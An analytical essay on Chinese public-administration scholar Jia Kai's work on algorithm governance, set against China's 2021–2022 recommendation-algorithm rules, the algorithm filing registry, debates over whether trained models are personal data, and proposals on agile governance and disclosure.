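# Jia Kai on governing algorithms, and China's algorithm rules

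## Who is Jia Kai, and what do China's algorithm rules require?

Jia Kai (贾开) is a Chinese scholar of public administration who studies how governments should regulate algorithms, the computational procedures that rank search results, recommend videos, set prices and assign delivery orders. He also writes about digital platforms, companies that connect groups of users, such as riders and diners, and set the rules for their dealings. His main papers on both subjects came out between 2019 and 2023. During that period, the Chinese government introduced rules on recommendation algorithms and opened a registry in which many companies must record these algorithms, so readers can compare what Jia proposed with what the state did.

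### Career and writings

Jia trained as an engineer before he turned to policy. His staff page, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *贾开*, lists a first degree in electronics from Tsinghua University in Beijing, a master's from the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a 2017 doctorate from Tsinghua's school of public management. From 2017 to 2023 he taught at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, in Chengdu. By 2022 he was an associate professor there and a researcher at Tsinghua's Center for Industrial Development and Environmental Governance. He moved to Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2023 as a tenured associate professor in its School of International and Public Affairs. His English profile, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Jia Kai* (2024), still lists the Tsinghua affiliation.

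Algorithms are only part of his output, which also takes in blockchain, digital taxes, environmental inspections and the overseas expansion of Chinese internet companies. The writings that bear on algorithms and platforms are these, in date order:

- *人工智能与算法治理研究* ("Research on artificial intelligence and algorithm governance", 2019) is the earliest. Jia later cites it for the risks of discrimination, opacity, polarisation and forgery.
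- *机器行为学视角下算法治理的理论发展与实践启示* (2021), with Xu Yanglan and Wu Wenyi, approaches regulation through "machine behaviour", the study of how automated systems behave in use.
- *算法可以中立吗？* ("Can algorithms be neutral?", 2021) is an essay on the gig economy.
- *人工智能伦理问题与安全风险治理的全球比较与中国实践* (2021), with Xue Lan, compares how China and other countries handle the ethics and safety risks of AI.
- *算法社会的技术内涵、演化过程与治理创新* (2022) deals with the "algorithmic society", its technical basis and how it developed.
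- Jia's *数字平台经济的分配影响与治理改革* (2022) asks how platforms divide income and proposes three reforms.
- *算法全球治理* (2022), by Jia, Zhao Jing and Zhou Kedi, sorts the international disputes that arise when algorithms cross borders.
- *应对不确定性挑战* (2023), by Jia, Zhao Jing and Fu Hongyu, defines "agile governance" of algorithms: regulation that officials revise as they and the companies learn about a technology.
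- *数字福特与数字后福特* ("Digital Fordism and digital post-Fordism", 2023) is about the organisation of digital production and who gains from it.
- *合作的互联网* ("An Internet with Cooperation", 2024) is a book with Hu Ling.
- "AI Security as a Global Public Product" (2024) is a research report that Jia drafted and released at that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

The term 算法治理 in these titles, literally "algorithm governance", can mean either governing algorithms or governing by means of algorithms, and Chinese authors use it for both. In the 2022 paper on cross-border disputes, Jia and colleagues use it to mean rules on how people develop and apply algorithms. Zhang and Li, in *Paradoxes and Paradigm Shifts in the Logical Presuppositions of Algorithmic Governance*, use it to mean a new way of running a government with AI software, which they want to bring back under political control.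 Both meanings can apply to the same software, such as a program that scores a person's risk of committing a crime, which an authority uses to govern and which Jia and colleagues discuss as something to regulate. The regulatory meaning is the one that matters for comparing Jia with the Chinese rules.

### The rules of 2021 and 2022

The rules took shape in a little over four months. On 27 August 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft and gave the public until 26 September to comment. DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, published an English version, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). The draft left enforcement to the Cyberspace Administration and its local offices.

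Before that deadline, on 17 September, nine bodies issued a policy document known as the Guiding Opinions. Xinhua's *China to tighten regulation of algorithms related to internet information services* (2021) reported it at the end of the month, and DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021) gives the full text. The nine were the Cyberspace Administration, the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department, five ministries (education, science, industry, public security and culture), the market regulator and the broadcasting regulator. The Guiding Opinions are instructions to local offices and set no fines. Their stated goal was to build, over about three years, a system of "algorithm security governance" with risk monitoring, security assessments, ethics reviews, filing and the punishment of violations. Political aims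 appear throughout. Companies are to use algorithms to spread "positive energy", the Party's phrase for uplifting content, and to keep to the correct political direction. The document also urges companies to disclose their algorithms' optimisation objectives and decision standards, which is more than the binding rules later required.

Those binding rules are the Recommendation Provisions, which four bodies issued on 31 December 2021: the Cyberspace Administration, the ministries responsible for industry and for public security, and the market regulator. The rules took effect on 1 March 2022. The official text is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021). DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) provides a translation and notes on changes since August.

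The final rules were stricter than the draft in some ways and looser in others. The regulators raised the maximum fine from 30,000 to 100,000 yuan, still a trivial sum for a company the size of Tencent. They added an article on older users, and another that forbids providers from using algorithms to unreasonably restrict other internet companies or act as monopolists. But they dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" and its express ban on self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own businesses. They also rewrote users' right to an explanation.

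The rules cover more than the word "recommendation" suggests. Article 2 lists five types of algorithm that supply information to users online: those that generate or synthesise content, those that personalise it, those that rank and select it, those that search and filter it, and those that dispatch work or make decisions. The Provisions therefore apply to video feeds and to the systems that assign orders to couriers.

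Article 16 requires providers to tell users clearly that they use algorithmic recommendation and to publish the basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms "in a suitable manner". It does not require them to disclose source code, the weights of different factors or the reasons for a particular result.

Article 17 gives users some control. A provider must offer either a version of the service that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. The "or" matters, because a company can comply with a feed ranked by general popularity, and that is still an algorithmic feed. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags that describe their personal characteristics and steer what they see. (The draft would have let them revise the tags too.)

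The draft gave users the right to demand an explanation and a remedy if they believed that an algorithm had a major influence on their rights and interests. Under the last paragraph of Article 17 in the final text, the provider "shall give an explanation and bear related liability according to the law" where its algorithm has such an influence. This duty no longer depends on what the user believes, and users no longer have an explicit right to an explanation.

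A higher law, the Personal Information Protection Law, still provides a right of this kind. Its Article 24, in force since 1 November 2021, applies to automated decision-making with personal information, meaning the use of software to evaluate people or to decide what they are shown, offered, charged or assigned. It requires transparent decisions and fair results, and it forbids unreasonable differences between individuals in price and other terms of trade. Companies that push information or marketing in this way must offer an untargeted option or an easy way to refuse. If an automated decision has a major influence on a person's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and may refuse a decision made by automated means alone. Users therefore lost less from the change to Article 17 than a comparison of the two texts suggests, at least where a company has used their personal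 information.

Article 20 requires providers that dispatch work to protect workers' lawful rights to pay, rest and leave. They must also "establish and perfect" their algorithms for assigning orders, calculating and paying wages, setting working time, and rewarding and penalising workers. The article lists what these algorithms must cover but does not define what would make them fair. It was a response to public anger over the conditions of food-delivery couriers.

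Article 21 forbids sellers from using algorithms to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms based on consumers' preferences or trading habits. The Provisions do not define "unreasonable".

The penalties depend on which duty a company breaches. If it breaches the duties on disclosure, user choice or filing, and no higher law covers the case, the authorities may issue a warning and order it to correct the breach. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they suspend updates to its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The rules set no such penalties for breaches of Articles 20 and 21, which cover workers and prices. Article 32 leaves those breaches to other applicable laws and regulations, so enforcement depends on labour, consumer and competition law. In April 2022 the Cyberspace Administration announced a nationwide enforcement campaign to its provincial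 offices, in a text DigiChina translated as *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022).

### How filing works

Algorithm filing (算法备案) is the duty to register details of an algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Article 24 of the Provisions limits this duty to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilisation capabilities", that is, services through which people might form opinions together or organise. The Provisions do not define either phrase. The criterion suggests that the filing rule puts influence on public opinion ahead of harm to individuals, since an algorithm can do a great deal of harm to one person's pay or credit without affecting public opinion.

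A provider that meets the test must file online within ten working days of launching its service. It enters its name, the form of the service, the field of application and the type of algorithm, uploads its own assessment of the algorithm, and proposes the text for publication. The national or provincial office then has thirty working days to decide. If the materials are complete, it must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. Otherwise it must refuse and give its reasons. Article 25 mentions no test other than completeness. The provider must then display the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the public entry. It must report any change in the filed information within ten working days and cancel the filing within twenty working days of closing the service. A company that gets its filing through false or concealed information loses it and, in serious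 cases, faces the suspension and fine described above.

The first thirty entries in China's algorithm registry appeared in August 2022 and included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan and Du (2022) found that a public entry was usually a single page with six short answers. The social network Weibo described the algorithm behind its "hot search" list as adding up search popularity, discussion popularity and dissemination popularity, then multiplying the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". The entry leaves out how Weibo measures any of these quantities. Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could more or less have guessed the formula.

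The regulator gets more information than this. Sheehan and Du worked through the registry's user manual, which includes screenshots of the forms. Companies must name each open-source and self-built data set they used to train the model and give its source. They must also state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment as a PDF. Other screenshots show only the headings of further sections, among them "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism". Sheehan and Du found no sign that filing gave the government direct access to algorithms or their code, as some observers had assumed. Their evidence is good on what companies are required to submit, but it cannot show how fully companies answer or what officials do with the answers.

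### How later rules reused the registry

The next two sets of rules used the existing filing system. The first, on "deep synthesis" (synthetic text, voices, images and video), took effect in January 2023. The lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that it extended filing to the companies that supply the underlying technology as well as those that run the service. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for its products for business clients.

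The Interim Measures on generative AI followed in July 2023. Article 17 requires providers whose services can sway opinion or mobilise people to follow the existing filing procedure in the Recommendation Provisions. In practice there are two filings, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, who read Chinese legal commentary and interviewed lawyers who had guided companies through the process between April and June 2024. The original filing remains and is largely a formality. Generative AI products open to the public then go through a much harder one, in which the company gives officials test accounts before launch and may have to retrain the model several times until the officials are satisfied.

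Angela Huyue Zhang has described the result as mere registration, while Sheehan considers it closer to licensing, because officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan's view for public chatbots. According to Bit Wise, however, the sources contradict one another on details such as who starts the process, and the procedure kept changing.

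The regulator publishes running counts for the generative AI filing and had accepted 190 models by August 2024. In January and February 2026, 48 more services completed the filing and 46 applications or functions completed a separate registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Companies whose models do not pass adjust them and try again, but the published lists include only successes, so outsiders cannot tell how many models have been turned back or for how long.

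## What does he count as an algorithm to be governed?

The Recommendation Provisions list five types of algorithm but do not define the term. In their 2022 paper on algorithms that cross borders, Jia, Zhao Jing and Zhou Kedi do not define it either, but they sort algorithms by how closely they depend on data and by whose interests they affect, to work out which body of law should apply to each.

### Why they give up on a technical definition

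A common definition describes an algorithm as a procedure that follows steps in order and finishes after a finite number of them. Jia and colleagues object that this definition fits only sequential algorithms. Parallel, distributed, analogue and quantum algorithms differ from those in essential ways, and engineers keep inventing new techniques. They say a general definition may be possible but is very hard to give for now.

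This matters to them because governments negotiating over "algorithms" may not be discussing the same thing. One delegation may have trade secrets in mind and another fake news, whereas in talks on climate change or infectious disease, governments know what the subject is.

The authors therefore look at three forms that algorithms take in the world: a software product that companies can trade, code that a machine can execute, and a digital rule that shapes how people live and work. The digital rule fits a point they take from the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, that algorithms (Lessig's own word was "code") now regulate behaviour alongside social custom, market contracts and law. For example, a formula that decides which shops a customer sees works like a rule, though no legislature passed it.

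These forms show what there is to govern, but they do not separate the legal issues. A software product can raise questions of both intellectual property and national security. Executable code can raise the same security question, along with others about data exports and open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. So the authors look for better criteria.

### The two dimensions and the grid

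Jia and colleagues think data protection law suits only some algorithms, though many scholars and officials treat algorithm governance as a branch of data protection. For example, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has an article on automated decisions, and in 2019 a British parliamentary committee proposed extending privacy law to the models that companies use to profile people. To decide which algorithms data protection law suits, Jia and colleagues use the data–information–knowledge–wisdom model, a hierarchy of concepts they take from a 1989 article by Russell Ackoff.

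Data, on this model, are records of objects or events. Information is data that someone has processed for a purpose: a statistics office collects figures on the economy (data) and publishes them in tables (information). Both describe facts. Knowledge is guidance on how to do something, and wisdom is judgement about whether it is worth doing, given its value and effects. From the ladder the authors derive three strengths of tie between an algorithm and data:

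- **Strong:** developers extract the algorithm from a particular dataset, so that it amounts to "information".
- **Moderate:** the algorithm takes data only as an input and works out an answer with a logical model, which makes it closer to "knowledge" or "wisdom".
- **Weak:** the designer fixes the rules in advance, and data from the surroundings do not change them.

The tie to data does not distinguish every issue. A company's secret formula and a program with military uses may both be fixed code, but the company wants protection against copying, while a government may want to keep the program from leaving the country. The authors therefore add a second dimension, the interests at stake. These can be private (a person's or a company's), collective (a group's, often a nation's) or public, here meaning shared by the whole world. The two dimensions give nine cells, and the authors fill eight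 of them.

| Tie to data | Private interests | Collective interests | Public interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Personal data crossing borders | "Important data" crossing borders | (empty) |
| Moderate | Search-engine rankings | Fabricated content and fake news | Open databases |
| Weak | Intellectual property | Export controls on technology | Open-source communities and platforms |

"Important data" is a Chinese legal category for data closely related to national security, economic development or the public interest. Private companies also hold such data. The authors' examples include models built from shopping transactions, ride-hailing trips and the preferences of news app readers.

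Search rankings are on the grid because a company may alter its results to satisfy one government and then show the altered results in other countries. Open-source platforms are there because in 2019, during the trade war between the United States and China, people worried that GitHub might cut off engineers at the Chinese firm Huawei. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, is an American company. It said that it was subject to American law but that worldwide access to open-source code would continue for the time being.

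The authors hardly explain the empty cell, remarking only that open-source algorithms are mostly general logic without a close tie to data. But the cell is empty partly because of how they classify trained models. Their open-database case covers models that developers train on shared public databases, such as collections of face photographs. By their own definition, an algorithm extracted from a particular dataset has a strong tie to data, yet they class the tie here as moderate, apparently because such databases serve science and, in their view, carry no risk from data exports. This is circular, because the tie was supposed to show whether data law should apply, and here the supposed absence of a data-law problem seems to decide how strong the tie is. A trained model that its developer publishes for anyone to download would also belong in the empty cell.

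### The rule, and a driverless car

Jia and colleagues derive a rule from the grid. The more closely an algorithm is tied to data, the more regulators should treat it as they treat data, rather than as a technology, product or service under other laws.

The paper illustrates this with its opening example of a driverless car, which is reliable only if its developers have tested it on the roads of many countries. Road-test data can involve national security, so governments restrict its export. A company could instead train a model in each country, carry the models across the borders and combine them. The example raises the question of whether governments should allow this.

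The authors do not place the car on the grid, but their definitions make it easy to do. The model has a strong tie to data because the developers extract it from a particular dataset, and national security is a collective interest. The model therefore belongs with important data, and under the rule exporting it would need much the same clearance as exporting the recordings, which largely closes off the workaround. A braking rule that an engineer wrote by hand for the same car would have a weak tie, and regulators would handle it as intellectual property or controlled technology.

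This treatment makes sense only if a model retains information from its training data. The authors believe it can, and warn that companies that export models to get around limits on personal data may expose the data anyway. Lawyers disagree about the legal implications.

### Can a trained model be personal data?

Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, argue that some models can. They describe two attacks that can work even if the attacker can only query the model. In "model inversion", someone who already holds some facts about people in the training set uses the model to recover more facts about them. Researchers did this to a model for dosing an anticoagulant and recovered patients' genetic markers. Others reconstructed faces from a face-recognition system so well that skilled online workers could pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. "Membership inference"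 reveals only whether someone's record was in the training set, but that can still be harmful if, for example, everyone in the set had dementia.

Veale and colleagues make their legal argument by analogy. The GDPR treats records as personal data even after someone has replaced the names with codes, because a person with the key can reverse the process. They compare a vulnerable model to the coded records, and the other facts an attacker has to the key.

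If they are right, people gain rights over models. Some of these rights look useful. For example, a company that acquires a model might have to publish where it came from. Others look unworkable, since one person's objection might block all use of a model trained on thousands of people. They also find it arbitrary to make rights depend on a security flaw, when much harmful profiling probably involves models that nobody can invert. For these reasons they call the idea a "regulatory experiment" and "far from advisable as a foundation for future algorithmic governance". Jia and colleagues cite them as recommending that the GDPR govern such models, which is a much stronger claim than they made.

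Leiser and Dechesne (2020) replied in *Governing machine learning models* that a model holds correlations, not records that anyone could look up, correct or delete. In the face example, a person made the identification with help from outside the model. They also read a 2016 ruling by the EU's top court as counting only lawful means of identification, and they argue that these attacks are crimes. They think criminal law and trade-secret law, which pushes owners to keep their models secure, deal with these attacks better.

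The argument from illegality seems the weakest part of this, because a patient whose genetic markers leak is no safer if the leak was illegal. The point about records is better because it explains why rights designed for databases fit models badly.

Jia and colleagues put a model extracted from a dataset on the "information" rung of the ladder from data to wisdom. Leiser and Dechesne use the same ladder but put trained models on the "knowledge" rung. This disagreement is awkward for the grid because the choice of rung determines which law applies, and the ladder does not establish which rung a model belongs on.

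Europe's data protection authorities, through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), later refused to give a general answer. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), national authorities must judge each model separately. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the data from it or that queries would bring the data out, even by accident. The authorities must consider every means that the owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A few months earlier, Hamburg's authority had concluded that large language models do not store personal data. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, a commentary from a privacy professionals' association, finds that the two positions conflict. It also counts 161 uses of "may" or "might" in the opinion and predicts that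 national authorities will diverge.

The EDPB's test suggests a way to fix the grid, because it depends on what someone can get out of a model, whereas Jia and colleagues look at how the developers made it. Under the EDPB's test, two companies could train models on the same dataset and fall under different laws if one of them added carefully chosen random noise during training to hide each person's contribution. Regulators could then test how strong the tie is between a model and its training data. The EDPB deals only with personal data, but one could also ask whether anyone could recover sensitive locations from the driverless car's model.

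### The face-recognition figures

Jia and colleagues argue that countries should maintain open databases together. As evidence, they report that face recognition fails for 34.7% of Black women and only 0.8% of white men. They blame the training databases, IJB-A and Adience, and say that white men make up 79.6% of the photographs in IJB-A and 86.2% in Adience.

The numbers are from Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), but the description is wrong in several places. They tested gender classification, in which software labels a face as male or female, not face recognition, which identifies a person. They ran programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from six countries, grouped by skin type, not race. IBM's program had the 34.7% error rate, for darker-skinned women. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%, from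 Face++.

The database percentages cover lighter-skinned people of both sexes. Lighter-skinned men alone made up 59.4% of the people in IJB-A and 41.6% of those in Adience.

A bigger problem with the causal claim is that Buolamwini and Gebru could not check it. They examined IJB-A and Adience, which are benchmarks for testing software, and the three companies did not disclose their training data. Skewed training data may well explain the errors, as Buolamwini and Gebru suggest. Their work does support the need for representative test sets, because an average score hid the failures on darker-skinned women. The programs they tested were also commercial products, which belong in the private column of the grid, so they are poor evidence about models that developers build from public databases.

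### One recommender, six cells

A video app's recommender is hard to classify in practice. Its developers train a model on users' viewing records, which are personal data and, at sufficient scale, may also be important data. The app ranks items much as a search engine does, it may spread fabricated news, and its code is a trade secret. If a government also restricts exports of the technology, the app fits all six cells in the private and collective columns.

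Jia and colleagues accept that the sorting cannot be permanent. Because technology and business change, they say regulators should periodically reassess the tie to data and move issues accordingly, in line with "agile governance". Reassessment deals with an algorithm that changes over time, but it does not help when an algorithm falls into six cells at once.

A better defence is that the table's cells are labelled as issues, not algorithms, and one app can raise six issues under six bodies of law. But then a regulator has to ask again in each dispute how closely the algorithm depends on data. The table also doesn't help when the laws conflict, for instance when a user's right to an explanation conflicts with a company's trade secret.

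None of the grid's eight cases is an algorithm that assigns orders to couriers or sets their pay, though the Recommendation Provisions cover both. The authors probably left these out because they were writing about disputes between countries.

### Their advice to China

Jia and colleagues recommend that China start from existing international arrangements on data flows, such as the privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the G20's work on "data free flow with trust", and decide what else belongs in them by its connection to data. Negotiators already know these arrangements, and poor control of algorithms undermines control of data. But the arrangements are a weaker starting point than Jia and colleagues suggest, because their list includes the Safe Harbour agreement between the EU and the United States, which the EU's top court struck down in 2015.

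They also advise China to begin with the least divisive issues, open-source software and open databases, and to let companies and programmers' communities do much of the work. Progress on these might ease the harder disputes. Their example is encryption, whose export the American government controlled strictly after the Second World War and relaxed at the end of the century, partly because open-source software had made the controls hard to enforce. Yet they warn in the same passage that a single country can use open-source communities and databases to suppress another's industries, which, if true, makes these issues harder to start with than their advice implies.

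The authors want China to improve its domestic law on intellectual property, false content and search results, where national rules exist but governments disagree, before it seeks a global consensus. They regard even Singapore's and Russia's laws against fake news as experiments. They do not discuss the Recommendation Provisions, which had put duties on search and ranking algorithms within China three months before the paper came out in June 2022.

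## How would he regulate automated decisions, and do China's rules do so?

Jia wants officials to revise the rules on algorithms as they and companies learn how the software behaves. China's filing system helps them learn some of this, but it includes no review by outside experts and gives the public little to examine.

Opacity and discrimination, two of the risks for which he cites his 2019 article, are closely linked. When outsiders cannot follow how a system works (a "black box"), discrimination is hard to detect and responsibility is hard to assign. An Jincheng (2023) explains in *算法透明层次论*, an article on levels of transparency, that a deep neural network passes data through hidden layers of calculation that people cannot easily observe or check. If such a system harms someone, a court may be unable to establish who was at fault or what caused the harm. For that reason, Xu Ke and Cheng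 Hua (2022), in *算法悖论与制度因应*, want companies to assess their algorithms before using them, as well as answer for damage afterwards. Gu Xin and Guo Fenglin (2025), in *算法偏误的公共治理*, trace bias to the logic of the algorithms, the limits of human reasoning and feedback from users. They find that governments, companies and civic groups have all tried to reduce it, but that these efforts have not been broad, deep or sustained enough.

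### A third way

Jia, Zhao and Fu present agile governance as an alternative to two older approaches. "Inclusive self-regulation" lets developers deal with problems themselves, for instance by building privacy protection into a product. Under conventional supervision, the state sets limits by law, as the GDPR does. The three argue that neither approach works well now that algorithms function as rules for so many people. A company has its own interests in the rules it writes for its users, and officials who legislate early have to guess what the software will do.

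They identify three difficulties: shared ignorance, unclear goals and dependence on relationships. Their remedies are shared learning, peer review and repeated rounds of feedback and revision. They draw these from three cases about the risks of synthetic media, the fairness of crime-risk scores, and responsibility for what recommendation algorithms show people.

When face-swapping and voice-cloning tools first reached the public, for example, neither their makers nor officials could know which uses would do the most damage.

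Crime-risk scores show why goals can be unclear even when everyone agrees on fairness. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that a program many US courts use to predict reoffending was biased against Black defendants. Such a program is hard to judge partly because of arithmetic. Suppose 40 of every 100 defendants in group A reoffend, and 30 of every 100 in group B. In both groups, 60% of the people a program labels high-risk reoffend, as do 20% of those it labels low-risk, so the label means the same thing for everyone. But to get these figures, the program must label 50 people in group A high-risk and only 25 in group B. It wrongly labels as high-risk 20 of the 60 people in group A who would not have reoffended (33%), and 10 of the 70 in group B (14%).

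A regulator could demand equal error rates instead, but then the label would mean different things in the two groups. Peer reviewers can reveal this choice but can't make it, because they may agree on every number and still disagree about which kind of fairness matters more. Someone with public authority has to decide, and agile governance needs an account of who that is.

"Dependence on relationships" is the least clear of the three difficulties. It may mean that responsibility for harm depends on how the people involved affect one another. In a recommendation feed, for example, what a user sees depends on the engineers who designed the ranking, the people who uploaded the videos and the user's own past clicks.

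### Where the idea came from

The term "agile governance" was in official use before Jia and his co-authors theorised it. Liu Tianlong's 2025 study of the filing duty, *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, traces the term to a 2018 white paper by the World Economic Forum. In 2019 a national expert committee adopted it in China's principles for AI governance. The same year, Zhao Jing and Xue Lan argued for agile governance in an article on regulating new industries. Xue, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, also wrote the 2021 comparison of national policies with Jia.

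Jia, Zhao and Fu set out to define agile governance because they thought people had accepted its importance without being clear about its content. The term is still easy to use loosely. Wang Songlei's *迈向敏捷治理* (2025) gives its core features as balance among many interests, flexible response, dynamic adjustment and cooperation. Few regulators would object to any of these, and it's hard to say what would count as failing to follow them, whereas one can at least check for peer review.

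Jia's paper on agile governance cannot have shaped the Recommendation Provisions, because it came out in January 2023, a year after the regulators issued them. Neither of his 2022 papers on algorithms and platforms discusses the Provisions. Where the rules resemble his proposals, the 2019 principles are a simpler explanation than his influence, because they were available to both Jia and the drafters.

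### What regulators can learn from filing

Liu describes filing as agile governance in practice. In this account, companies assess themselves and tell the regulator about difficulties with filing, and the regulator then corrects the rules.

China has done some of this. Companies must keep their filed information up to date, which should give officials a fairly current picture of who runs which kind of algorithm. Regulators also extended the system to synthetic media and generative AI as the technology changed. Liu reports that 940 synthetic-media products had completed filing by April 2024. Public chatbots go through rounds of testing and retraining before launch, which is the closest the system comes to repeated feedback.

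But officials may learn less from the ordinary filing than it seems. Sheehan and Du, working from the registry's user manual, described the questions about training data as compulsory. In December 2022, An registered an account and found that the fields for the model, the training data and their sources were marked optional, and that a company could leave them blank without affecting its filing. Only company details and basic facts about the algorithm were mandatory. The live form is better evidence than the manual, although the regulator may have changed the form since.

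The filing procedure has no peer review, since no step involves outside engineers, academics or other companies. Lessons from filings are also not shared very widely. The published lists of generative AI services include only successes, so each company has to find out for itself, or from its lawyers, what went wrong for others.

### What kind of legal act is a filing?

Liu supports filing but thinks its legal status is unsettled. Some Chinese scholars treat it as a licence that a company needs before it can offer its service. Others treat it as official confirmation that the algorithm meets the requirements, and a third group as simple notification, which leaves the company fully responsible. Liu prefers a fourth view, that filing is an "administrative fact", meaning that officials collect and publish information without directly changing anyone's rights. The answer matters to a company that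 is sued and wants to know whether its filing number is any defence.

The scope is also unclear because the Provisions don't define "public opinion properties" or "social mobilisation capabilities". Companies have to rely on an older rule on security assessments, which lists forums, blogs, chat groups, public accounts, short videos, livestreams, mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one), and any other service that gives people a channel for public opinion or can mobilise them for particular activities. This last category makes the list almost as open-ended as the undefined terms.

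Liu also objects that companies fill in much the same template whatever the risk, and largely choose what to publish. The proposed remedies include grading algorithms by risk and by their connection to the public interest, letting people ask companies questions before registration, and adding a channel for complaints.

These criticisms are more convincing than some of the solutions. Liu argues that filing should not be a licence, because a barrier to entry would hold back technology, but then calls for strict review and firm approval beforehand, which is effectively a licence. Liu cites the ten-day deadline in support of prior review, but under the Provisions the ten days start when the service launches. Liu would also let companies use algorithms they developed themselves without filing or disclosing them, if they could explain them. Since the large platforms build many of their own algorithms,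 this could exempt much of what the registry covers.

Agile governance helps define which services the rules cover, because officials could publish a list and amend it every year. It does less to settle the legal status of a filing, and may make that status less clear. A company can't tell what protection a filing gives if the procedure keeps changing, as it did for chatbots in 2024.

### How much should companies disclose?

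An thinks the Chinese rules are inconsistent on transparency. Under the Guiding Opinions of September 2021, algorithms should be transparent, whereas Article 12 of the final Provisions only "encourages" providers to make their rules for searching, ranking and recommending more transparent. The contrast is slightly overstated, since the disclosure duties in Article 16 are binding. But the duties do differ greatly in force, and An proposes to sort them deliberately.

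| Strength of duty | How it works | Where An would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Comply, or explain why not | Publishing source code; choosing models that are easy to understand |
| Neutral | The procedure is fixed, the content is open | Explanations to users; filing of parameters; impact assessments and audits |
| Rigid | No exceptions, and serious consequences | Telling people that an algorithm is making the decision |

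The sorting depends first on each duty's purpose. If disclosure is only a means to something else, such as finding evidence of discrimination, another means might work as well, so the duty can be weak. A argues that openness is also valuable in itself. It lets people understand and respond to decisions about them, and makes companies behave better because they know others are watching. Duties that serve these ends should be stronger. Whether they are rigid or neutral then depends on how much they involve technical details that vary between models.

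The evidence that being watched has an effect comes from a dispute over the food-delivery company Meituan. After a press investigation into how its delivery-time estimates put pressure on couriers, Meituan disclosed and improved the algorithm, even though legal liability would have been hard to prove. This is a good example of public pressure but a weaker argument for disclosure rules, because the pressure came from journalists and Meituan published its explanation afterwards.

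An models the middle row of the table on a shareholder's right to inspect a company's accounts. The company may refuse, but it must reply within 15 days and give its reasons, and a court can settle the dispute. Under a similar rule for algorithms, a company could decline to explain its whole model, but it would normally have to tell someone who asks why their credit-card application failed and what would have changed the result. Engineers can find this out by changing one detail of the application at a time and running it again, even if they can't see how the model works.

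An sees the registry's optional fields as sensible flexibility of the same kind. The comparison falls short because the regulator gets no reason for a blank field, whereas the shareholder gets one for a refusal.

Of these proposals, the neutral duties fit agile governance best. What companies disclose can change with the technology, while the deadline and the duty to reply stay fixed. The neutral duties would also give individuals something to enforce, which a cycle of learning between officials and companies does not.

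### What users know and want

Users are largely absent from that cycle, but a survey by Xu and Cheng offers some evidence of what they might contribute. In December 2021, Xu and Cheng sent a questionnaire to 15 million people through a survey website and the payment app Alipay. It had 27 questions on algorithms and a few on the respondent's background.

About 56% of people surveyed were unclear about whether companies used algorithms, and 65% did not understand what the algorithms did or why. Only 8% had read any of the relevant rules. But 93% thought companies owed users some explanation, with 54% content with a simple one and 38% wanting detail. If they disagreed with a result, such as a credit score, 76% wanted a person to check it.

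Respondents' behaviour was often at odds with their fears. Nearly 80% thought that algorithms put users' interests at some risk, but only 7% wanted everyone to see the same advertisements. Xu and Cheng call this the "algorithm paradox", after the "privacy paradox", in which people say they value privacy but give their data away. They suggest several causes, including manipulative design, poor information and a reasonable judgement that the convenience is worth the risk, but the survey cannot distinguish between them.

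The sample is a problem because the researchers received 6,941 valid replies, fewer than one for every 2,000 questionnaires, and two-thirds came from men. They respond that the replies cover a wide range of ages, regions and incomes, and that they were looking for people with real experience of algorithms. But people who care about algorithms were probably still keener to answer, so the figure of 93% may be too high for the public as a whole. The finding about ignorance is more reliable, since people with no interest in the subject probably know even less. The survey was also done before the Provisions took effect, so it can't show what they achieved.

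Xu and Cheng would start with basic facts about each algorithm, add a plain account of how it works, and provide reasons and human review when someone disputes a result. They also want public education, because disclosure does little for people who can't interpret it. The one-page registry entries provide at most the basic facts.

Complaints could provide the feedback Jia wants. About 53% of respondents had never reported harmful content such as rumours or pornography, and two-thirds of those who had reported it said it kept appearing just as often. Bad filters could explain this as easily as companies ignoring complaints. A regulator who collected the complaints alongside the filings could find out which was the cause.

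### When feedback misleads

Learning from results works only if the results are informative. Zhang and Li, who write about governments that use algorithms to make decisions, give the example of predictive policing. If a program wrongly marks a district as high-risk, the police send more officers there and make more arrests. The arrests seem to confirm the prediction and go back into the program as new data, so the error grows with each round.

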